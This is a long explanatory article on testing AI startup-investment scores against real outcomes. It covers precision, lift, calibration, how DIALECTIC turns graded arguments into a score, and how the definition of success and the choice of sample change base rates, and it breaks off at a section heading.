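# Testing AI investment scores against startup outcomes: calibration and precision when successes are few

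## What an investment score claims and how it can be checked

Venture capital funds buy shares in young companies, usually ones with little revenue, and hope to sell the shares at a profit some years later. Several research groups have built AI systems to help funds choose companies. Some of these systems use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write arguments for and against investing in a startup, grade the arguments, and turn the grades into a single number. A fund can then rank companies by that number or set a cutoff. The makers usually backtest such a system by applying it to companies that investors considered some years ago and comparing its choices with what became of those companies. Few startups succeed, so a backtest on hundreds of companies may include only a few dozen successes, and the system's picks may include only three or four. With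 so few successes, it is hard to know how much the test can show about the reliability of the scores.

### From thousands of companies to a few investments

Venture capital firms consider far more companies than they can back. Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2019) surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms for *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* and found that the average firm screens 200 companies a year and invests in four. For each completed investment, the firms reported considering 101 companies, meeting the managers of 28, discussing 10 among the partners, investigating 4.8 in detail (due diligence) and offering terms to 1.7. The two sets of answers imply different investment rates, one company in 50 and one in about 100. The survey ran from November 2015 to March 2016, according to the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *How Do Venture Capitalists Make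 Decisions?* At that time, firms found only 2% of their deals through quantitative analysis of data.

Surveys rely on what investors remember, but *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) uses the records of one early-stage fund in Chicago. Between August 2015 and December 2021, the fund considered 8,815 deals, analysed 366 of them in depth and invested in 114, or 1.3% of the total.

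Most investments that come out of such a funnel still lose money. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, looked at US startups that received their first venture funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss. Only 6% returned more than five times the money invested, and that 6% produced about half of the gross return. Stanford (2025), in *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market*, written for the data company PitchBook, estimates that around 80% of investments return no more than the original stake and fewer than 5% return 20 times the stake or more. The two estimates use different cutoffs, so they are not evidence that results have got worse. *Private Equity Portfolio Companies* (2020), which covers more than 45,000 holdings of buyout and venture funds, shows the same pattern for venture capital, with many worthless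 investments and a few that create most of the value.

Venture returns are concentrated in a few investments because a fund can lose no more than its stake, while its possible gain has no fixed limit. Sequoia Capital put $12.5 million into Google in 1999, and by 2005 the holding was worth over $4 billion, more than 320 times its cost. If a fund had made 100 investments of that size and all but Google had become worthless, it would still have more than tripled its money.

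Kerr and colleagues treat the failures as a necessary part of finding out which startups will succeed. Google's success was uncertain in 1999, when Yahoo and AltaVista dominated search, and other investors turned it down. Early funding therefore works as an experiment. In their example, a project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, so it loses $10 on average. The fund can first run a test that has a one-in-ten chance of a good result, which would raise the project's chance of success to 10%. A project that passes is worth $890 on average after its cost, so the fund should be willing to pay up to $89 for the test, even though nine in ten tests will give a bad result.

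### Ranking, precision and probability

The most modest claim the maker of an investment score can make is that it ranks companies by how likely they are to succeed. Statisticians use the word discrimination for a score's ability to rank successes above failures. One common measure takes every possible pair of one success and one failure and calculates the share in which the success has the higher score. If two of ten companies succeed, there are 16 such pairs. If those two rank first and fourth, the first scores higher than all eight failures and the other scores higher than six, so the success has the higher score in 14 of the 16 pairs, or 88%. Random scores would get about 50%.

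Even experienced investors can find it hard to predict which startups will return the most. Partners at one large and successful venture firm scored each company at the time of their first investment, and Kerr and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.1 between those scores and the eventual return multiples. But the firm had already turned away the companies it liked least. A score could separate good companies from bad among all those a firm considers and still fail to rank the few it funds.

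Another claim is that a stated share of the companies a system picks will succeed. That share is the system's precision. *DIALECTIC* (Bae, Malberg and colleagues, 2026) makes both claims for an argument-writing system. It reports that companies with higher scores are more likely to succeed, and that the system matches the precision of human investors. The paper does not present the score as a probability. The score is the difference between the total grades of the arguments for and against, adjusted for caution, so a score of 10 does not mean a 10% chance of success.

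The most specific claim gives a company a probability of success, such as 10%. A single outcome can hardly settle whether that was right, because the company either succeeds or it does not. A tester therefore has to gather all the companies that received 10%, see whether about 10% of them succeeded, and do the same at other levels. The scores are calibrated if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. *The Gaining Paths to Investment Success* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the output of its system, MIRAGE-VC, as a "calibrated success probability". However, its headline results are the precision of the top five picks and F1, a score that combines precision with the share of successes found, and neither measures calibration.

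### A thousand startups and fifty picks

Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 startups succeed by some agreed definition and date. A system picks 50 of the 1,000, and 4 of its picks succeed.

| | Succeeded | Did not succeed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked | 4 | 46 | 50 |
| Not picked | 16 | 934 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all companies that succeed, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Precision is the share of the system's picks that succeed, here 4 of 50, or 8%, though this figure is quite uncertain because it rests on only four successes. Recall is the share of all successes that the system picked, here 4 of 20, or 20%. Lift is precision divided by the base rate, here 8% over 2%, or 4, which means the system found four times as many successes as the one a fund would expect from picking 50 companies at random.

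A lift figure is hard to interpret without its base rate. Precision cannot exceed 100%, so the highest possible lift depends on the base rate. That maximum is 50 in the example and 4 in the backtest of DIALECTIC, where a quarter of the companies succeeded.

Jang and Kaplan found that 32% of the companies the Chicago fund invested in later raised at least $10 million in venture funding, compared with 15% of those it analysed and turned down. Among companies it never analysed, the share was 10%, or 7% within the Midwest, the fund's target region. If success means raising that amount, these figures imply a base rate of roughly 8% to 10% and a lift of three to four. The fund's help to its companies could explain part of the difference, but Jang and Kaplan think selection is the more likely explanation, partly because the fund did not concentrate on operational support.

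Accuracy, the most familiar measure, is the least useful one here. It is the share of all companies that the system classifies correctly, counting both the successes it picks and the failures it rejects. The system classifies 938 of 1,000 companies correctly, for an accuracy of 93.8%. A rule that rejects every company, and so never leads to an investment, has a higher accuracy of 98% because it is right about all 980 failures.

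Accuracy becomes more misleading as successes get rarer. In *PHBench*, Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen (2026) linked 67,292 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new products, to records of later funding. Only 528 launches, or 0.78%, led within 18 months to a Series A, usually the first large institutional funding round after seed funding. A model that rejected every launch would therefore be 99.2% accurate. Ihlamur and colleagues want models judged by measures that emphasise precision, including precision among the 50, 100 or 200 highest-scoring launches, because an analyst can review only so many in a week.

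### What a wrong pick costs

A system can usually buy precision by picking fewer companies, at the expense of recall. Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025), in *VCBench*, asked nine language models to identify successful founders among 9,000 anonymised profiles, 9% of which belonged to successes. DeepSeek-V3 was right in 59.1% of its picks but found only 3.0% of the successful founders. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 69.1% of them, with a precision of 12.6%. To put the models in order, Chen and colleagues used F0.5, which combines the two measures:

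F0.5 = (1.25 × precision × recall) ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

For the invented system, this gives (1.25 × 0.08 × 0.20) ÷ (0.02 + 0.20), or about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues describe F0.5 as weighting precision twice as heavily as recall. The difference is larger when measured by the counts in the table. If the number of correct picks stays at four, one more wrong pick lowers F0.5 as much as four more missed successes.

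Researchers disagree about whether that trade-off suits a venture fund. Ihlamur and colleagues defend it because analysts' time is scarce and a fund that misses a company may still find it another way. Bae and colleagues hold that, at the same early screening stage, missing a strong company is worse than evaluating a weak one. Because returns are skewed, their argument is stronger wherever a miss is final, since losing one Google outweighs a great many wasted meetings. If a pick leads straight to an investment, the fund loses its stake on each wrong pick instead of an hour, and the case for precision is much stronger.

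Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, object to F1 and related measures altogether. These measures ignore correct rejections and do not properly account for how serious each kind of error is, although the group allows that correct rejections may hardly matter in some fields outside medicine. They would start from the decision and ask how many false positives are acceptable for each true positive. A surgeon who performs advanced surgery whenever the chance of cancer is at least 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. The invented system picks 11.5 failures for every success, so a fund's partners can ask whether they would accept that many fruitless meetings to find one good company.

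### Good rankings with bad probabilities

The two-by-two table doesn't require the system to state probabilities. But suppose it gives one probability to each of its 50 picks and a lower one to each of the other 950 companies. A tester can then add up all 1,000 probabilities to get the number of successes the system forecasts, and compare that with the 20 that occurred.

| Probability for each of the 50 picks | Probability for each of the other 950 | Successes forecast | Successes observed | Lift of the top 50 |
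|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 115 | 20 | 4 |
| 8% | 1.7% | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| 2% | 2% | 20 | 20 | 1 on average |

The probabilities in the top row are far too high, but they put the companies in the same order as those in the middle row, so measures of ranking are the same for both rows. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing all of a cancer model's probabilities by 100 would leave its ranking measures unchanged but make even patients at extreme risk appear safe.

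The bottom row has the opposite problem, because its scores are perfectly calibrated but don't rank the companies. All 1,000 companies receive the base rate of 2%, and exactly 2% of them succeed. Since they are all tied, a fund that wants 50 of them has to choose at random.

How much the top row's error matters depends on how a fund uses the scores. A fund that only wants to know which 50 founders to call can tolerate the error, but it is too large for a fund that weighs the chance of success against the price of the shares. A deal that pays ten times the stake if the company succeeds, and nothing otherwise, returns four times the stake on average if the chance of success is 40%. If the chance is 8%, the deal loses a fifth of the stake on average.

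The checks on a score mostly have to be done in order because they depend on one another. A tester first needs to know how the system turns arguments into a number, then what counts as success and how common it is, since precision and lift are meaningless otherwise. The next check is whether the outcomes have leaked into the data or the model, because a system that has access to the outcomes is not forecasting. The tester can then ask how far a precision based on four successes might be from the true one, and whether the scores can be converted into well-calibrated probabilities. If the developers tried many systems or settings and reported the best, the tester has to allow for that before comparing the result with human investors and simple rules. The last check, which takes the longest, is to record forecasts for companies whose outcomes nobody knows yet and wait for the results.

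## How a model turns arguments for and against into a score

Bae and colleagues' DIALECTIC system gives each company a single number, the decision score. It produces the score through a chain of prompts to one language model, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which writes questions about the company, answers them, argues for and against investing, and grades the arguments.

### Collecting the facts

The process starts with the same four questions for every company: how its sector, stage and location fit the fund's strategy; who the founders are and what they have done before; what the product does and what protects it from imitation; and how large the market is and how fast it is growing. The model breaks each question into a tree of smaller ones suited to the company's industry. For example, it might split a question about market size into questions about the total market, the part the product serves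 and the part the company could realistically win. It might then split the question about the total market into questions about customer segments and industry revenue.

The model answers the questions in the tree from the bottom up. It can search the web to answer the smallest questions, and it builds the answer to each larger question from the answers below it. Each answer must be under 50 words. The questions and answers form the fact base that the model later uses to write its arguments.

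Bae and colleagues adapted the trees from an earlier method, ProbTree, but left out its step of estimating a confidence for each answer and using it to choose between answers. The fact base therefore records a founder's documented career and a rough guess about market growth in the same way, unless the wording of an answer conveys doubt.

### Writing, attacking and rewriting

The model uses the fact base to write five arguments for investing and five against. The prompt describes the model as an experienced investor and "a great storyteller", and lists the criteria for a good argument. The prompt for the arguments against adds that a lack of data is not a good argument. That rule could matter for young companies, since having no named customer may be a warning sign.

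Each argument then goes through a cycle of three steps:

1. As critic, the model takes the opposite side and uses the fact base to attack the argument in three or four sentences.
2. As evaluator, it reads the argument and the critique and grades the argument from 1 to 7 on each of 14 criteria. The sum is the argument's quality score.
3. As refiner, it rewrites the argument with the fact base and the grades in front of it. The prompt tells it to "reach better argument quality scores".

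In the version that Bae and colleagues tested, the arguments go through two rounds. All five on each side stay in until the last round, when the lowest-scoring one drops out, leaving four. The paper calls this "survival of the fittest", but it removes only one argument per side, so rewriting probably changes the final set more than selection does.

The decision score compares the survivors:

decision score = total quality of the arguments for − total quality of the arguments against + τ

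The last term, τ (tau), is a fixed adjustment that reflects how cautious the fund is. The system recommends investing if the result is above zero. A cautious fund might set τ at −20, so that the score for investing has to exceed the score against by more than 20 points. Because τ is the same for every company, it moves the cutoff without changing the ranking.

With 14 criteria graded from 1 to 7, an argument scores between 14 and 98. Each side's four arguments total between 56 and 392, so the difference between the sides can run from −336 to 336 before the adjustment. Suppose the arguments for a company score 85, 82, 80 and 78, a total of 325, and those against score 80, 78, 75 and 71, a total of 304. The difference is 21. Adding the adjustment, τ = −20, gives a decision score of 1, and the system recommends investing. If the evaluator had graded one argument in favour a point lower on one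 criterion, the score would be 0 and the system would reject the company.

Chance alone could produce a change of that size. Bae and colleagues ran every step after the answers at a temperature of 0.5, a setting that lets the model's output vary from run to run. A tester can measure this variation by scoring the same companies several times. If a typical company's score moves by 20 points between runs, a 10-point gap between two companies means very little.

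### What the criteria reward

Bae and colleagues took the 14 criteria from a general taxonomy of argument quality and adapted them to venture capital. The criteria fall roughly into three groups.

| What the evaluator grades | Criteria |
|---|---|
| The premises and how well they support the conclusion | Local acceptability, local relevance, local sufficiency, cogency |
| Presentation and persuasive effect | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness, arrangement, effectiveness |
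| How the argument stands in the wider debate | Global acceptability, global relevance, global sufficiency, reasonableness |

All 14 criteria count equally, so the six on presentation and persuasion can supply up to 42 of an argument's 98 points. Credibility here means that the author seems trustworthy to investors, and emotional appeal means that the argument puts them in a receptive mood. If rewriting lifts those six grades from 4 to 7, an argument gains 18 points and a side with four such arguments gains 72, without any new facts about the company. Some qualities are also counted twice, because cogency depends on whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient, and each of those already has its own criterion.

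A well-made argument can still rest on a false premise. The evaluator has limited means of detecting this because its prompt contains the argument and the critique but not the fact base. It can catch a false claim if the critique exposes it or if the model happens to recognise it as false. The critic will probably also miss an error in the fact base itself.

Even a true premise may have no bearing on whether the company will succeed. Most startups, for example, can truthfully say that their market is growing. The important question for a forecast is how much more often successful companies have a given feature than failed ones do, and none of the 14 criteria measures this directly. Relevance and sufficiency come closest, but they rely on the model's impression of how coherent an argument is.

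The best argument for this design is that it treats both sides the same way. The model writes the same number of arguments for each side, grades them on the same criteria and revises them for the same number of rounds. Any gain that revision gives both sides equally cancels out in the subtraction, so the remaining gap may reflect how much good material the facts contain for each side. This works only if it is easier to argue well for the side that turns out to be right.

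*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) describes a way to test whether a persuasive wrong answer can beat a correct one, using factual questions with known answers. One model gives the correct answer, another gives a persuasive wrong one, and a third chooses between them and states its confidence. The tester counts how often the wrong answer wins and gives more weight to confident mistakes. Investment arguments are harder to test this way because nobody knows the right answer for years.

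While developing DIALECTIC, Bae and colleagues found that argument grades kept rising with more rounds of rewriting, but the system's ability to pick out successes improved for two rounds and then declined. They suspect that too much rewriting makes arguments repetitive or takes them off topic. This pattern is what one would expect if the later rewrites improved only the grades, though chance may explain part of it because the trial used only 129 companies.

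### Equal scores, unequal chances

In the earlier example, 20 of the thousand startups succeed. Two of the thousand, companies A and B, receive identical grades for all their arguments, so both have the difference of 21 worked out above. The main argument for A is that most of its customers have renewed their contracts, and for B that its market is growing fast. Both facts are true. The other arguments for and against both companies cite things that are equally common among successes and failures.

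| Fact | Successes that share it | Failures that share it | Success rate among companies that share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most customers renewed | 12 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 12 of 110, or 10.9% |
| Market is growing fast | 16 of 20 | 784 of 980 | 16 of 800, or 2.0% |

Renewals are six times as common among successes (60%) as among failures (10%). Statisticians call this figure a likelihood ratio, and multiplying the starting odds by it gives the new odds. A startup picked at random has odds of 20 to 980, so A's renewals raise its odds to 120 to 980, a 10.9% chance of success. Fast market growth is equally common in both groups (80%), so its ratio is 1 and B's chance stays at the base rate of 2%. The decision score gives A and B the same score, even though A is more than five times as likely to succeed.

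Adding up grades can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a second argument for A is its low rate of customer losses, which restates the renewal figure. It could add another 80 points without giving the fund any new information. If the second argument were instead based on a separate fact that was also six times as common among successes, and the two facts were otherwise unrelated, A's chance of success would rise to about 42%. The evaluator might well give both versions of the second argument the same grade.

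Serious flaws can count for too little. An argument that a company has lost the legal right to sell its only product can score no more than 98, while a fluent but ordinary complaint about competition might score 80.

### Systems that output probabilities

In some designs, the model directly assigns a weight to the evidence. *LLM-AR* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write rules about founders and a separate program to do the final calculation. The data covered 6,000 US founders, 10% of whom had built a company that sold or went public at a valuation above $500 million, or raised more than that amount. For each founder in a training batch, the model was given the outcome and wrote an explanation for it. It then condensed the explanations into rules of the form "if a founder has these traits, then success" or "then failure", each with a probability.

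The system next tests each rule against the outcomes of other founders. For each rule, it samples 1,000 training cases, finds the founders who match and calculates what share of them succeeded or failed. The model then uses those shares to revise its rules and drops any that match too few people or predict poorly. Precision rose from 36.1% with the first set of rules to 59.5% after the rounds of checking and revision, but recall fell from 14.2% to 8.7%.

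A program called ProbLog applies the finished rules to new founders. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a founder gets 0.7 for education and 0.2 for work experience, and a rule gives the two together a 0.6 probability of leading to success. ProbLog multiplies the three numbers and returns 0.084, or 8.4%. It calculates success and failure separately. The system picks a founder only if the success figure is above one threshold and the failure figure is below another, so it can reject a founder who has strong points but also serious warning signs.

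The two figures come from different rules, so they need not add up to 100%. They are also hard to read as forecasts, because the 0.7 and 0.2 in the example express how strong the founder's traits are, and multiplying a strength by a probability does not give a frequency. The sample matters too, because successes make up 10% of it but only about 1.9% of the real population. If 40% of the founders who match a rule succeed in the sample, only about 10% would be expected to succeed in the real population, assuming the traits distinguish successes from failures equally well there. The output still needs the same kind of conversion and checking as a decision score, but it is at least partly based on observed success rates.

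*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that comes closer to the calculation for companies A and B. The system gives a language model one piece of evidence at a time and has the model judge how strongly that piece supports each possible outcome. Fixed rules turn the replies into likelihoods, and a formula combines these with a base rate. When several items come from the same source, the system keeps only one, which reduces the repetition that inflates a sum of grades.

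Chen, Zhao and colleagues compared LEAP with the usual method, in which a model reads all the evidence at once and states a forecast. Given the same evidence, LEAP was 1.7 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate with each of the five models tested. In a closer study of part of the data, it cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 18.4 to 8.8 points. Removing the base rate hurt LEAP more than removing any other component and made its calibration worse than the usual method's. DIALECTIC's formula has no base rate. But the LEAP benchmark mixes forecasts with questions that test a model's ability to find information, and LEAP's likelihoods are the model's own estimates, whereas LLM-AR checks its rules against outcomes.

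There is also evidence against separating the steps. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) found that explicit updating with likelihoods the model had estimated was less accurate than letting the model revise its own probability as it read. Researchers have not settled which method is better for forecasts in general, and neither comparison used startups.

### Do better arguments lead to better forecasts?

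*Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (Huang, Alrassan and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation between the quality of language models' reasoning about stock portfolios and the portfolios' performance. The researchers had the models debate how to divide a portfolio, followed each portfolio through one quarter of historical prices, and graded the reasoning on its logic, evidence, treatment of alternatives and causal claims. Over 210 runs, the grades had a correlation of 0.03 with returns and 0.07 with the Sharpe ratio, which measures returns relative to volatility. More demanding prompts raised the average grade from 0.72 to 0.84, on a scale from 0 to 1, but did not consistently raise returns.

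The study is a reason to doubt that good reasoning grades mean good investments, especially because its grades leave out emotional appeal and style, which might make them better predictors of results than DIALECTIC's. But share prices over a single quarter are very noisy, and even if all 210 runs were independent, the data would be compatible with a true correlation of about 0.2. The study also did not test DIALECTIC's formula. Huang and colleagues averaged the grades of all the debaters, while DIALECTIC subtracts one side's grades from the other's, and that gap could carry information that the average misses.

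A simpler method is to ask a model to list reasons for and against before it gives a probability. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models and 100 questions about events such as elections and price changes. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

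Asking the model to list pros and cons improved the score by 0.009 compared with just asking for a forecast, and a simulated debate improved it by 0.003. Neither gain was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of prompts tested. Two prompts clearly worsened the score. One told the model to use Bayesian reasoning (updating a starting probability as evidence comes in) and worsened it by 0.030, and the other, named "Propose-Evaluate-Select", worsened it by 0.033. Those two prompts also moved the forecasts furthest from 50% without making them more accurate. The models date from 2024 and worked from single prompts, so stronger models that can run searches may respond differently.

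Murphy's system searches the web and keeps a running note with a probability, the main evidence for and against, and open questions. He tested the system with and without the note on about 400 questions. His measure rescales the Brier score so that a perfect forecast scores 100 and always forecasting 50% scores 50. The note raised the score by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, but made no clear difference for GPT-5.4 (−0.4). The gains for the two Gemini models are convincing, but the experiment cannot show how much of them came from listing the evidence rather than from the other parts of the note.

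Other studies let several models discuss a question. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three models forecast 202 events, read one another's reasons and forecast again. The error fell by about 4% in groups of three different models that all had the same information. It rose slightly in groups of three copies of one model, by an amount that chance could explain. The 4% gain is small and comes from one of four comparisons, and the study did not correct for multiple comparisons.

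Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) found a similar pattern in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*. Before each round of the 2026 football World Cup, three small models from different companies discussed who would win and agreed on a probability. Over 44 events, the agreed forecasts were more accurate than the average of the models' independent ones. The best model's independent forecasts were more accurate still, although nobody could have known beforehand which model would be best. Discussion among copies of a single model did not improve results in two other tasks, estimating the number of disks in a jar and judging research papers.

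DIALECTIC uses one model in every role, so these results suggest that it may gain little from the exchange. The comparison is imperfect because the models in both studies were used to improve a shared forecast, while DIALECTIC assigns them opposing sides. One advantage of fixed sides is that they cannot converge by giving up their positions, since the prompts never allow either to concede. Huang and colleagues found that debaters tended to converge in this way, and that a change meant to preserve disagreement improved the Sharpe ratio by 0.14.

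Copies of one model can also benefit if they start with different information. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on 250 questions from a prediction market. A standard debate between three copies that read the same documents had a Brier score of 0.1815. Giving each copy some documents that the others had not seen improved the score to 0.1647. The best method that used a single forecaster scored 0.1937. A constant forecast of 23.2%, the share of questions that resolved as "yes", would have scored 0.1782, better than both the single forecaster and the standard debate.

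Part of that improvement may come from how the copies communicated. When copies shared all the documents and exchanged arguments and sources but hid their probabilities, they scored 0.1649, almost the same as when the documents were split. On a second set of 231 questions, however, splitting the documents was clearly better. DIALECTIC draws the arguments on both sides from the same fact base.

Brier scores depend partly on calibration, so Li and colleagues also measured discrimination alone. They took pairs of questions, one that resolved yes and one that resolved no, and calculated the share in which the yes question got the higher forecast. A constant forecast scores 50%. The standard debate scored 71.1%, slightly below the best single forecaster's 72.2%. On the second set of questions, the debate scored slightly higher, 69.4% against 67.2%. The debate could therefore rank events, but not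 much better than one model working alone.

The nearest comparison for startups comes from Bae and colleagues, who also gave the model the same kind of fact base and asked in a single prompt whether it would invest, yes or no. The precision of those answers was comparable to that of their full system. The clearest advantage of the full system is that it can rank companies, which yes-or-no answers cannot do. But a tester could ask the model for a probability straight from the fact base and rank the companies by that. If the two rankings did equally well, the predictive value of the score would come from the facts and not from the debate, though the arguments might still help investors understand a company.

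## Defining success and finding the base rate

Before comparing scores with outcomes, a tester must decide what counts as success and how long to wait for it. Researchers have made these decisions very differently, and the share of successes in their data ranges from under 1% to 25%.

| Test | Cases | What counts as success | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIALECTIC | 259 European startups on five funds' watchlists | A Series A or later round by 1 September 2025 | 25.1% |
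| PHBench | 67,292 launches on Product Hunt | A first Series A within 18 months of the launch | 0.78% |
| VCBench | 9,000 founders, mostly in the US | A sale or stock-market listing above $500 million, or more than $500 million raised | 9% in the sample, 1.9% in the market |

The cases differ as much as the definitions of success do. For VCBench, Chen and colleagues paired each founder with their most recently founded company, usually one started between 2010 and 2018. The models' input was the company's industry and an anonymised summary of the founder's education, jobs and earlier exits. It included nothing about the company's product or anything that happened after its founding.

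To build PHBench, Ihlamur and colleagues collected 288,692 Product Hunt posts from 2019 to 2025 and kept those featured on the site's front page. Models use 61 features of each launch, such as votes, comments, rank and team size. The researchers set aside 20% of the launches as a test set and keep its outcomes private. They also keep each company's launches in the same part of the data, so a model cannot learn a company's outcome from one launch and reuse it for another.

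### What the definitions leave out

Funding rounds are a popular measure of success because they are public and have dates. Investors care more about whether they can sell their shares at a profit, but Gastaud, Carniel and Dalle (2019) point out in *The varying importance of extrinsic factors in the success of startup fundraising* that the prices at which investors buy and sell are rarely public. If a tester counts every acquisition as a success, the successes will include some that returned less than investors had put in, while counting only funding rounds treats a profitable company that never needed more money as a failure.

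Whether a startup raises a Series A also depends on the judgement of other investors. A system that predicts Series A rounds well may have learned which companies investors like, and investors' tastes can change even when the companies don't.

Because venture returns are concentrated, the $500 million bar is closer to what a fund needs, but it does not measure returns either. A company that raised $600 million and then collapsed would meet it, while one that raised $3 million and sold for $300 million would not, even though its first investors might have made many times their money.

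VCBench leaves out companies with middling outcomes. Its failures are companies that initially raised between $100,000 and $4 million and then had no exit, listing or substantial further funding within eight years. A model tested on VCBench therefore only has to distinguish very large successes from companies that made almost no progress.

The definition of success can change the success rate severalfold. Y Combinator, a programme that funds startups in batches, has a 3.2% success rate by VCBench's definition. *Predicting success in the worldwide start-up network* (Bonaventura, Ciotti and colleagues, 2019) uses a different definition, under which 154 of Y Combinator's 953 investments (16%) succeeded.

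PHBench's success rate of 0.78% is low partly because of gaps in the records. PHBench searched Crunchbase, a database of startups and their funding, for the website addresses of the featured launches and found matches for only 8,275, or 12.3%. It counts the rest as failures, including any whose company raised a Series A that Crunchbase missed. Among the matched launches alone, the success rate is 6.4%. The true rate may be much closer to 0.78% than to 6.4%, because many of the unmatched products are probably hobby projects that never sought venture money, but nobody has measured it.

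The labelling rule also counts a company as a failure if it raised its Series A before the launch, and counts a company three times if it launches three products. The 0.78% is therefore a rate per launch, not the chance that a young company will raise a Series A.

### How long to wait

A company that succeeds after the tester's deadline counts as a failure. Suppose that only 10 of the 20 successes among the thousand startups happen before the deadline. The base rate falls from 2% to 1%. If two of the system's four successful picks are among those 10, its precision falls from 8% to 4% and its lift stays at 4. But if the system is good at finding companies that grow slowly, perhaps only one of the four has succeeded by then, which would reduce its precision to 2% and its lift to 2 even though its picks are just as good.

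Companies in the same test may also have unequal time to succeed. The first funding rounds in DIALECTIC's sample date from January 2021 to February 2023, so by September 2025 some companies had had more than four and a half years to raise a Series A and others only two and a half. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in VCBench. When they published the benchmark in 2025, a company founded in 2010 had had about 15 years to reach $500 million, while one founded in 2018 had had less than eight.

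For nearly all launches, PHBench gives companies the same 18 months to raise a Series A. Of its 528 successes, 29.4% came more than a year after the launch, so a 12-month deadline would have cut the base rate from 0.78% to about 0.55%. Ihlamur and colleagues note that 18 months is about twice the median time to a Series A (265 days). However, they calculated that median only from rounds raised within the 18 months, so it cannot show how many companies raise one later. Their funding records end in April 2026, before the 18 months were up for launches after October 2024. They estimate that this affects fewer than 35 of the 2025 launches.

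A very short wait before judging success makes testing faster but changes what the test measures. *YC Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) ranked 196 startups in a Y Combinator batch just before they presented to investors, about three months into the programme, and counted the top 20 as successes. The ranking used revenue or other business figures for the 11 companies that had made them public. For the rest, it used the number of times Google's results mentioned the company during the programme.

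A forecast based only on Google mentions from before the application deadline identified 14 of the top 20, a precision of 70%. For most of the companies, however, this means earlier mentions predicted later mentions. The same forecast identified 6 of the 11 companies with business figures. Benhenda intends the ranking as a proxy for outcomes that take seven to ten years, but has not yet checked whether it predicts them.

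### From 3,441 companies to 259

Bae and colleagues started with 3,441 entries on the five funds' watchlists and ended with 259 companies. They removed most of the others so that the system would use only information available before each company's first funding round.

| Step | Companies left | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Export the watchlists | 3,441 | not known |
| Remove duplicates, missed deals and Series A investments | 3,401 | not known |
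| Match with current funding records | 2,192 | 21.6% |
| Remove companies with no date for a first round | 1,715 | 23.4% |
| Remove companies that the funds added after the round was public | 587 | 18.7% |
| Remove companies whose round came after February 2023 | 462 | 22.0% |
| Match with Crunchbase records from January 2022 | 259 | 25.1% |

Readers can also work out from the table how the excluded companies fared. Only eight or nine of the 125 companies with later rounds succeeded, or about 7%. These companies had less than two and a half years to raise a Series A, and investors had become more cautious by then, so the low rate does not mean they were worse companies. In the last step, Bae and colleagues removed 203 companies they could not find in the January 2022 records. About 18% of those succeeded, compared with 25% of the companies that stayed, so companies that are easy to document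 seem to do better.

The appendix is inconsistent about these numbers. Its text gives the final number of companies as 637 and in places dates the watchlist entries to January 2021 alone instead of the whole year, so an outsider could not reconstruct the sample exactly.

The result comes from European startups that a fund had noticed early, that Crunchbase already listed in January 2022, and that announced a first round by February 2023. A fund cannot filter its current watchlist this way because it does not yet know which companies will raise a first round. The base rate on a real watchlist is probably lower. If none of the 1,209 companies without funding records went on to raise a Series A, the rate for the whole list would be about 14%. With a lower base rate, a smaller share of the system's picks would succeed, even if it were just as good at telling successes from failures.

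### Good years and bad years

Base rates also change over time. Ihlamur and colleagues calculated the share of launches in each year that led to a Series A within 18 months:

| Launch year | Launches | Series A rounds | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6,122 | 48 | 0.78% |
| 2020 | 7,264 | 94 | 1.29% |
| 2021 | 10,097 | 108 | 1.07% |
| 2022 | 8,448 | 42 | 0.50% |
| 2023 | 11,991 | 66 | 0.55% |
| 2024 | 5,826 | 40 | 0.69% |

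These figures cover the training and validation data. The rate for companies launched in 2020 was 2.6 times the rate for those launched in 2022, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The 2020 companies were looking for money during the funding boom of 2021, while the 2022 companies were looking after it had ended.

Changes in the base rate can make a system look better or worse than it is. Ihlamur and colleagues measured their best model by average precision, which summarises precision over all possible cutoffs and is close to the base rate for a random ranking. Average precision fell 42-fold between the 2021 and 2024 launches, which they attribute to the base rate, though that fell by only about a third. Each year's figure is based on 3 to 16 successes, so chance could explain much of the rest, and the launch data may also have become less informative.

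Success rates also differ between industries. Among launches that Product Hunt tagged "API" (tools that let programs exchange data), 2.98% led to a Series A. Picking all of those launches, with no other information about them, would have given an investor a lift of 3.8. To find out whether a system can judge individual companies, a tester should also compare its picks with other companies from the same year and industry.

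The training and test sets in PHBench contain the same mix of years. A fund cannot rely on such a match, because it has to choose companies now and will not know the success rate for this year's companies for some time. Ihlamur and colleagues plan to train models on launches up to 2023 and test them on later ones.

### Adding successes to the sample

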